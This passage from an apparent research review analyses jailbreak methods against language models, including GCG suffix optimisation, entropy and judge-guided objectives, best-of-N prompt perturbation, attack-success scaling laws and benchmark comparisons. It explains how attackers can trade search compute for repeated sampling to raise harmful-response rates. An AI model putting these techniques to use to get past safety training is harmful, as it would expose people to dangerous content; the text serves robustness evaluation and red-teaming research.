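Using a judge also makes each step slower. In one measurement on Llama 3, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds. With the new objective, a step took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Of those 13.2 seconds, 8.9 went on computing how each candidate swap would change the probabilities of the long responses, 3.4 on generating responses and 0.6 on judging them. Over a set of full attacks, the new objective made the average step 9.4 times as long for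 GCG and 33.3 times as long for PGD, which tests only one new suffix per step and so can't spread the generation time over many candidates.

Slower steps can still be worthwhile if the search needs fewer of them. Geisler and colleagues compared the objectives by running time on 50 requests, letting ordinary GCG take ten times its usual number of steps. On Llama 3, attacks using the new objective did better at most time limits. But the comparison counted successes with the same judges that had guided the new attacks, so some of the attacks' advantage may again come from exploiting those judges.

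## Studies that sample many responses to each prompt

Geisler and colleagues' attack samples and judges responses at every step, but their evaluation scores only one greedy response per request. Most evaluations of suffix attacks do the same. But an attacker can send the same prompt again and keep the best answer.

### What a single response can hide

If each response to a prompt has a probability $p$ of being harmful, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response among $k$ is

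$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each response has a probability $p = 0.02$ of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 50 responses is harmful is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The greedy response could well be a refusal every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about deployment, where a model that passes a small test may still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests.

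Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect without any jailbreak. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with any harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
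| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could again account for some of these successes, since an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo shows that the error rate on its responses was lower than that, but the rate could be higher on the other models' responses.

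### Dividing compute between searching and sampling

An attacker with limited compute must divide it between improving the prompt and sampling more responses. Beyer and colleagues studied this trade-off with five attacks: GCG, GCG with the REINFORCE objective, the mutation-based AutoDAN, PAIR, and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. They attacked Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, and a Llama 2 7B model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover after a harmful opening. For each of 100 HarmBench requests, they saved the prompt from every step of the search, sampled responses to it and scored them with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge. They could then calculate how well any division of compute between search and sampling would have worked.

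One GCG step takes about as much compute as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens, so a 250-step search takes about as much as sampling 23,000 responses. The standard evaluation samples only one response after the search. Shifting compute from searching to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute, or matched the standard attack's results with as little as a hundredth of the compute. The match usually required the least compute when a shorter search was followed by 100 to 200 samples. It made little difference whether the samples all came from the final prompt or from prompts throughout the search.

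The next table shows how much a GCG attack gains from more responses.

| Model | ASR, one response | ASR, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 6% | 37% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when they are judged on one response per prompt, but less robust when they are judged on 50. The number of responses matters more here than whether decoding is greedy or sampled. Across all the experiments, greedy responses succeeded 16.4% of the time and single sampled responses 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

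The gain remains after correcting for judge errors. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had flagged. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the greedy responses and 54% of the most doubtful sampled ones, where it had flagged only one response to the request. Beyer and colleagues use these checks to correct Llama 3.1's success rate from 32% to 25% for greedy responses and from 65% to 62% over 50 sampled responses, although 59% of 32% would be 19%. A harsher correction assumes that the judge is either right about every flagged response to a request or wrong about all of them. Success over 50 responses would then be 54% of 65%, or 35%, still well above 19%.

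### What the search changes in the responses

Beyer and colleagues also compared the prompt from each step with the first prompt, sampling 50 responses to each. If a search works, later prompts should succeed more often. Only the prompts from GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. AutoDAN's prompts improved only on the model with circuit breaking, and BEAST's only on Llama 3.1.

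AutoDAN was nevertheless the most successful attack on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, reaching 96% over 50 responses on both. It starts from hand-written templates that already worked well on those models, so the search had little to improve. PAIR draws a response at each of its 20 steps, so some of its usual success may come from repeated attempts. A high success rate for either attack is therefore weak evidence that its objective guided the search well.

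The judge's scores for GCG responses formed up to three clusters: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As the search proceeded, refusals became rarer, but the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed on three of the models and rose clearly only on the Llama 2 model. The probability of a harmful response is the share of responses that aren't refusals times the share of non-refusals that are harmful, and GCG mostly raises the first share. If 40% of non-refusals are harmful, removing every refusal would raise the success rate per response to only 40%. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose longer suffixes helped on Llama-2, where refusals were common, but not on Gemma-2, where they were already rare.

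The pattern was almost the same with the REINFORCE objective, even though it rewards harmful answers directly and so would be expected to raise the second factor too. Beyer and colleagues first suspected a mismatch between the judge that guided the search and the one that scored the results. They reran the attack with StrongREJECT in both roles and got similar results, and they leave the cause open.

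A change in the mix of requests could hide some improvement. Early in a search, most non-refusals probably come from easy requests. If the search later draws answers to harder requests, where fewer answers are usable, the overall share of non-refusals that are usable can stay level even while it rises on each request. This could happen with either objective, so the flat curves don't prove that the search leaves answer quality unchanged.

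### An objective without a target

An attacker who plans to draw many responses doesn't need any particular one to be the most likely. Beyer and colleagues therefore tried an objective with no target string and no judge, which makes the first word of the response as unpredictable as possible. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the response begins with token $v$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(s) = \sum_{v \in S} p(v) \log p(v)$$

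where $S$ is a set of allowed tokens that leaves out control tokens, such as the one that ends a response. The sum is the negative of the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, so lowering the loss spreads it more evenly.

Suppose the model that declines cooking questions begins its response with "I" (as in "I can't help with cooking") 97% of the time, and with "Sure", "Here" or "Place" 1% of the time each. The entropy is 0.17. If a suffix changes these figures to 40% for "I" and 20% for each of the others, the entropy rises to 1.33. The greedy response still begins with "I", so a test that scores only that response would probably show no progress, although 60% of sampled responses now begin with one of the other words.

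The next table compares this objective with the usual affirmative target, both optimised with GCG's search. Each cell gives the ASR for the affirmative target first, then for entropy.

| Model | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% / 56% | 87% / 79% | 20% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% / 64% | 79% / 84% | 37% / 29% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 7% / 3% | 11% / 7% | 2% / 1% |
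| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 4% / 5% | 52% / 55% | 4% / 1% |

When one response is sampled per prompt, the entropy objective does worse than the target-string objective on every model after 250 steps. When 50 are sampled, Beyer and colleagues describe the two as comparable except on the model with circuit breaking. The gap on that model is only four requests out of 100, which is smaller than the gap on Gemma but large relative to the few attacks that succeeded. The clearest advantage of the entropy objective is its speed, especially on Llama 3.1, where it reached 64% attack success after five steps, compared with 46% for the target-string objective.

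Which of the two objectives does better on Llama 3.1 depends on how many responses the attacker draws, and this can only come from differences between requests. For a single request and a yes-or-no judge, the suffix with the higher chance of harm per response is better for any number of responses. Across requests, the order can change. Suppose one objective gives a 60% chance of harm per response on half the requests and none on the rest, while another gives 10% on every request. With one response per request, the first has an average success rate of 30% and the second 10%. With 50 responses, the first succeeds on half the requests and the second on more than 99%. The entropy objective seems to spread its success across requests, like the second objective in this example.

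A simpler way to get varied answers is to raise the *temperature* setting, which makes unlikely tokens more common throughout a response. Without a suffix, success on Llama 3.1 over 1,000 responses peaked at a temperature near 1 and fell sharply above that, as the text became incoherent. The entropy objective makes only the first token less predictable, so the rest of the answer can stay coherent. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that success on Qwen2.5-7B kept rising with temperature over the range they tested, but they warn that very high temperatures can produce meaningless text.

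Sampling without a suffix reached 46% on Llama 3.1 with 50 responses and 65% with 1,000, while the entropy objective reached 84% with 50. However, the entropy objective's 250 search steps use far more compute than the extra responses. The five-step search, which reached 64% with 50 responses, is a fairer comparison. If an entropy step takes about as much compute as an ordinary GCG step, the five steps and 50 responses together take as much as roughly 500 responses. The advantage over plain sampling is then about a factor of two in compute, which is useful but much less striking than 84% against 46%.

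The entropy objective also worked on the Llama 2 model with recovery training. Beyer and colleagues suggest that this training covered only certain openings, while the objective produces a wider range. But the affirmative target did almost as well on that model, so the variety of openings may not be the reason.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Some attacks use no loss. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) make random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters within words or changing their capitalisation, while keeping it readable. They sample one response to each version and stop when a judge flags a response as harmful. The attack doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to choose later changes, and it needs neither gradients nor probabilities from the model.

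With up to 10,000 attempts per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unmodified request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N reached 52% on Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, where Geisler and colleagues measured 2% for standard GCG. People reviewed every flagged response but counted partial answers as successes, so a looser standard may explain part of that gap. The two attacks also had very different numbers of attempts. Even so, the 2% clearly does not measure what a persistent attacker could get from the model.

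Success depended on the random changes to the prompt as well as the number of attempts. Across 500 attempts on the strongest text models from three companies, changing the prompt had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of repeating the original request. The attack also kept most of its effectiveness at temperature 0, where responses to the same prompt vary little.

The prompts found by Hughes and colleagues' attack do not work reliably. When they sent successful text prompts again at temperature 1, they got a harmful response about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluation that drew one response to each of these prompts would count most of them as failures. The attack succeeds without computing a target-string loss, so an attacker doesn't have to try to lower that loss, but the results don't show whether the successful prompts had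 a high or a low one.

Prompt optimisation still helps. Reaching 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 6,000 attempts, but only 274 when the prompt began with a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Hajra and colleagues found that sampling varied responses worked better than optimising prompts when each was used alone, but that combining the two was more efficient than either.

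### How success grows with more attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate roughly followed a *power law*:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points.

This is surprising, because the chance that every attempt on a single request fails, $(1-p)^N$, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the slower fall in the average failure rate to the requests that are hardest to jailbreak. Suppose one request has a 10% chance of producing harm per attempt and another has a 0.1% chance. After 50 attempts, the first has almost certainly succeeded and the second has a 5% chance of having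 done so, which gives an average success rate of 52%. Using the average chance per attempt, about 5%, for both requests would predict 93%. After that point, nearly all further increases in the average come from the second request.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how the chance of success varies between requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a method that uses each request's observed rate directly. They also compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth and reached 93% success after 1,000, compared with 75% for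 ADV-LLM. The ADV-LLM version they used had been trained on Llama 3, so this result measures how well its suffixes transfer to a different model. On Llama 3.1, ADV-LLM still had a small lead after 1,000 attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) casts doubt on the power law. Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, and the exponent $b$ kept growing instead of staying constant. On the two models tested, a five-parameter model fitted to the first 100 attempts predicted later results better than either a power law or Feng and colleagues' method. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. In a human check of responses from one model, 14% of those flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's classifier.

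Optimised suffixes may change how quickly attack success rises as more responses are sampled. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the failure rate falls slowly, as a power law, without a suffix, but exponentially with a strong suffix from GCG or AutoDAN. They attribute this to the suffix giving even the most resistant request some minimum chance of a harmful response, so that no request keeps the average failure rate high for long. On a stronger GPT model, the failure rate still fell as a power law even with an attack suffix.

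Biroli explains exponential curves differently. A test set has a limited number of requests, and once only the hardest one remains, the average follows that request's exponential curve. This accounts for the change in Biroli's data, but this model doesn't cover iterative attacks such as GCG, so we can't use it to tell whether Halder and colleagues' suffixes have a real effect.

### Choosing an objective for rare answers

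The number of responses an attacker will draw affects how far it is worth lowering the loss. Suppose the cooking model gives usable instructions if and only if its response begins with "Sure, here", so that cross-entropy ranks suffixes perfectly.

| P(opening) | Loss | Success with one sampled response | Success with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1% | 39% |
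| 0.05 | 3.00 | 5% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 90% | 100% |

An attacker who gets only one response needs a loss as low as the one in the last row. For an attacker who draws 50, lowering the loss from 3.00 to 0.11 raises success by only eight points, and the compute would help more on a request whose loss is still 9. The average loss over several requests doesn't reflect this. A loss clamped at a floor near 3 would suit this second attacker better, as long as the target opening leads to a harmful response.

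An attacker or tester could also estimate the chance of harm directly, but ordinary sampling wastes most responses when harm is rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the waste with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(R_i \mid x)}{q(R_i \mid x)}\, J(x, R_i)$$

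Here $p$ is the original model's probability for response $R_i$, $q$ is the altered model's, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. If the altered model is ten times as likely as the original to write a given harmful response, that response counts a tenth as much. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could measure probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

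The ideal $q$ would be the original model's distribution reweighted by harm, which is also the distribution Xu and colleagues would draw attack targets from. Angell and colleagues used their method to measure risk on fixed prompts, not to guide a search. Even 500 samples per prompt would be far too many during a GCG search, but a tester could draw that many for the few suffixes left at the end.

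## Comparisons under one budget and one set-up

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that propose an attack and test it against older ones. These tests can show that the new attack did better under the conditions its designers chose, but not how it compares with an attack from another paper, because the models, requests, judges, budgets and search methods all differ. Even the same attack, standard GCG, scored 2% on Llama-3-8B in one paper and 42% in another.

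Researchers studying image classifiers largely solved this problem by running one standardised attack, AutoAttack, against every defence. *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* points out that jailbreak research has no equivalent yet.

### Why published success rates don't line up

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published claim that Generation Exploitation beat GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat by 89% to 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks tokens. Its designers drew 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For GCG, they drew only one response, using the suffix from its last step. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing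 at least one harmful response. A fairer test would have judged responses to 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced during its run.

They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study with the same requests and about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%. The two studies didn't use identical judges. Responses at that temperature can be incoherent, so the 83% may include many judge errors. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

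A judge can also make two equally robust models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, models A and B both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet it rates 46% of A's responses as harmful and 60% of B's. These figures imply that it wrongly flags 16% of A's harmless responses and 30% of B's, and misses 24% of A's harmful responses and 10% of B's. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators on identical responses and found a real case in which the choice of evaluator and cut-off changed which model looked more robust.

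The number of attempts can reverse a ranking too. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, with an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request. On Vicuna-7B, rephrasing led 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 responses and DeepInception one. When both were allowed five, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

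Success rates also don't measure how much effort an attack takes. In the usual test, both I-GCG and the attack in *TAO-Attack* succeeded on every request, so their success rates can't distinguish them. When neither could start from a suffix that had worked before, I-GCG needed 406 steps on average on Mistral-7B, while the attack in *TAO-Attack* needed 86. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of steps it took. This lowered GCG's scores by 7.0 to 8.7 points and left those of a one-step attack unchanged.

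Software differences also make attacks harder to compare. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found bugs in existing tools, including in how they format prompts, and reports that fixing such bugs improved attack success by up to 28%. Even correct programs can differ greatly in speed. When Ben-Tov and Sharif checked their version of GCG against a popular one, the two reached nearly the same average loss (0.60 and 0.63), but a run took about 60 minutes with theirs and 149 with the other. Running time therefore depends on the implementation as well as the attack method.

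### Fourteen search methods with the same loss

Ben-Tov and Sharif built the TROPT toolkit so that researchers could change one component of an attack and keep the rest. In their first study they changed only the search method. They used fourteen methods to minimise target-string cross-entropy on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. They ran each method on the same 15 requests for each model with three random seeds, for 180 runs per method. They limited each run to roughly the computation that one original GCG search needs, although a few methods stop by design long before that.

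For each combination of model, request and seed, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached, then averaged each method's ranks across combinations. A hard request can't distort this ranking, because every method is run on it.

PAL, a version of GCG that samples its candidate swaps slightly differently, came first with an average rank of about 3. Zhang and Wei's momentum method, MAC, averaged about 3.5 and GCG about 4.5. Gaps of less than 1.48 could be chance, so PAL was clearly better than GCG, but MAC was not clearly different from either. HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses the gradient to choose token swaps without checking their effect on the loss, came last by a clear margin.

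One of the fourteen methods, RAL, is a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. It averaged about 5, roughly level with GCG. Geisler and colleagues had found that even random swaps work well when a good loss is used to choose among them. The results for RAL and HotFlip suggest the same for the standard loss, since RAL, which checked the loss without using a gradient, did far better than HotFlip, which followed the gradient without checking the loss.

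Ben-Tov and Sharif then scored the responses with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge. Methods that reached a lower loss tended to be more successful, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). The loss correlated more strongly, at 0.96, with how closely the responses matched the target text. We would expect this if a low loss reliably produces the opening and a harmful answer usually follows, but with only fourteen methods, the difference between the two correlations could be chance.

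A correlation of 0.90 still leaves room for disagreement. If $d_i$ is the number of places by which method $i$ moves between the two rankings, and there are $n$ methods and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

For $n = 14$ and $\rho = 0.90$, the squared rank differences sum to about 45, so a method's rank by loss typically differs from its rank by success by nearly two places. The best method by loss could easily be third by success. Several of the fourteen methods are also so weak that almost any measure would put them near the bottom, which raises the correlation. The result shows that the loss can separate good search methods from bad ones, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the leading methods is best.

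With a third of the computation, the ranking of methods by loss was almost the same as with the full budget (agreement of 0.98), and with a tenth it was still similar (0.91). With a thirtieth, agreement fell to 0.58. Methods that build the suffix one token at a time did relatively better at small budgets because they lower the loss quickly and then stall. A very tight budget can therefore favour them over methods that reach a lower loss when given more computation.

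Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on a task with no refusals, moving a planted passage up the results of a text-retrieval system. The loss for this task measures the passage's similarity to users' queries, which is close to what the attacker wants. Across the fourteen methods, its agreement with success on unseen queries was 0.95. Agreement was only slightly lower for jailbreaks, at 0.90, although an affirmative opening is a much less direct proxy for harm.

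### Eight changes to one recipe

In their second study, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept MAC as the search method and changed other parts of the attack. The base recipe used plain cross-entropy on an affirmative target, with Gemma 3 12B as the model. They fitted each suffix to one of 15 requests, again with three seeds, and measured its universality as the average StrongREJECT score on 100 requests that the search had not used.

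| Change to the base recipe | What it replaces or adds | Median universality compared with the base recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | Replaces cross-entropy | Slightly lower |
| Clamped loss | Replaces cross-entropy | Lower |
| Attention term | Added to cross-entropy | Slightly lower |
| Refusal-direction term | Added to cross-entropy | Slightly higher |
| Text from a jailbroken copy | Replaces the target string | More than 1.5 times as high |
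| Imitation of a jailbroken copy | Replaces the target string and cross-entropy | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Handwritten starting suffix | Replaces a random start | More than twice as high, but less consistent |
| Handwritten template | Replaces the layout of the prompt | Highest of all |

Four of the changes keep the usual target and alter how the search scores it, and none brought a clear gain. Changing the target text helped much more, which supports Zhu and colleagues' view that the standard opening is a large part of the problem. For each request, Ben-Tov and Sharif used as the new target the first tokens of the answer from a copy of Gemma 3 with its refusal direction removed. Imitating the copy's probabilities for every possible token also helped, but both changes draw on the copy's own text, so that text may account for most of the gain.

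The template is the one that Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote by hand. Every suffix optimised inside it had a universality above 60%, but this was mostly due to the template. With a row of exclamation marks in place of a suffix, the template reached 72%, compared with 2% for the same marks after a plain request. Optimisation added at most about 6 points. On Llama-3-8B, however, the same template never worked without a search. How much the search contributes therefore depends on the model, and a study that uses a template needs to report how well the template works by itself.

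When each search had to find one suffix for ten requests at once, the clamped loss and the attention term, which had both fallen below the base recipe earlier, reached about 1.5 times its median. The clamped loss may help here because it directs the search towards requests on which the opening is still unlikely, which is also the aim of Xiao and colleagues' tail loss. The attention result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a similar term helped when they fitted one suffix to 25 requests. But Ben-Tov and Sharif ran only seven such searches for each recipe, so these gains are less certain than the others.

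Targets from the jailbroken copy did better still in this setting, at about 2.9 times the base median. Combining changes helped less. Adding the attention term to either the copy's targets or the template raised universality when the search used one request and lowered it when the search used ten.

These results measure transfer to new requests, so the second study would not show whether a suffix works better only on the request it was fitted to. The study also did not test the toolkit's objective based on a judge's score, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Geisler and colleagues' large gains would hold under equal conditions. The refusal penalties and the entropy objective are also missing from the comparison.

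### Averages, single suffixes and different targets

The correlation of 0.90 seems hard to reconcile with the evidence that a lower loss often does not bring more success. This may be because the studies compared different things. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked search methods by their averages over many runs with the same targets. Liao and Sun looked at individual suffixes, and Jia and colleagues compared different targets.

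An invented example shows how a loss can rank search methods well but individual suffixes badly. Two methods each produce three suffixes for the model that declines cooking questions. For simplicity, the model gives usable instructions only after the target opening.

| Suffix | P(opening) | Loss | Share of openings followed by instructions | P(instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, suffix 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
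| Method A, suffix 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Method A, suffix 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Method B, suffix 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Method B, suffix 2 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Method B, suffix 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Method B has the lower average loss (0.23 against 1.70) and the higher average success (38% against 9%), so the loss ranks the methods correctly. But an attacker who keeps the lowest-loss suffix of B's three gets the least successful one. The text the model writes after the target opening varies from suffix to suffix. This variation largely cancels out in an average over many runs, but not when the search has to choose one suffix.

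GCG makes such a choice at every step and again at the end. This would explain why Geisler and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues, improved GCG so much by changing how it selects candidates, even though the standard loss is good enough to rank whole methods.

Comparisons of loss between targets also fail, because the loss on a target doesn't measure whether reaching it leads to a successful attack. Jia and colleagues' target was harder to reach than the standard one, but attacks using it succeeded more often.

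How well the loss tracks success also depends on which requests it is measured on. *Claudini* (2026) tested five search methods on a task where the target string was itself the attacker's goal. The loss on unseen requests ranked the methods correctly by success, but a near-zero loss on the request used for tuning did not. Overfitting to the tuning requests could also explain why success levelled off in Xiao's universal attacks while the loss kept falling.

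Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't fit this account. They also kept the target fixed and averaged over many runs, but longer suffixes brought no gain on Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1. Gemma-2 hardly ever refused to begin with, and averaging can't help if the target opening rarely leads to an answer. The loss should therefore rank search methods well only when there are refusals left to remove and the target usually leads to an answer. Both conditions probably held in Ben-Tov and Sharif's first study. It included weak methods that would have left many refusals, and its targets were varied openings written by Claude Opus 4.6 rather than one stock phrase. Neither condition explains why Zhu and colleagues' longer suffixes didn't reduce refusals on Llama-3.1.

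Ben-Tov and Sharif have released the suffixes, responses and scores from all their runs, so others could test the explanation directly. If it is right, the correlation between loss and success should be much weaker among suffixes for the same model and request than among the averages of the fourteen methods.

### Which models the evidence covers

The four models in the first study have between 8 and 26 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The second study used only one of the four, and both relied on one judge. Only the developers can run these searches directly on the largest commercial models, because outside users don't have the access needed to compute the loss and its gradient. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that they did not tune each search method to each model, so a method that did badly might do better with other settings.

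Another gap concerns *reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer. A target string can be placed at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the final answer. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to reason about whether a request is safe, then attacked it with GCG. They placed the target at the start of the reasoning because optimising the start of the answer would have taken too much computation.

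The attack often disrupted the reasoning without producing a harmful final answer. In some cases the model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, ended the reasoning, and then gave a safe final answer. In others it opened affirmatively and then immediately refused. About 69% of responses contained the marker that ends the reasoning, and 93% of those were safe, as were 84% of the rest. The attack therefore succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with about 18% against a model that had learned to reason by imitating examples.

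Kim and colleagues judged only the text after the reasoning whenever the model marked where the reasoning ended. By that standard, an attack fails if the model gives a harmful answer in its reasoning and then a safe final answer. An attacker who can read the reasoning would still get the harmful answer, so the true success rate depends on whether the reasoning is visible to the attacker.

Tan and colleagues also had little success with GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, another reasoning model. The attack succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code, the latter far below the rates on two much smaller models. They suggest that larger models are harder to optimise against. But the models also differ in their safety training and in whether they reason, and the searches were short, so it is unclear which of these factors protected the larger model.

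Experiments that supply part of the model's output suggest that the beginning of the answer matters more than the reasoning. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) tested three commercial models with requests from AdvBench. Inserting harmful reasoning alone had almost no effect, but adding an affirmative opening to the answer raised the success rate to as much as 99%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the attempts, so even this combination does not work reliably on every reasoning model.

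If inserted reasoning has so little effect, making a few words of it likely may not achieve much either. Yet *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity at the start of its reasoning largely predicts whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often changes little. The two findings are compatible if the decision depends mainly on how the model has processed the request, not on the words it writes next. In that case, a suffix could make a compliant opening to the reasoning very likely without changing the decision to refuse.
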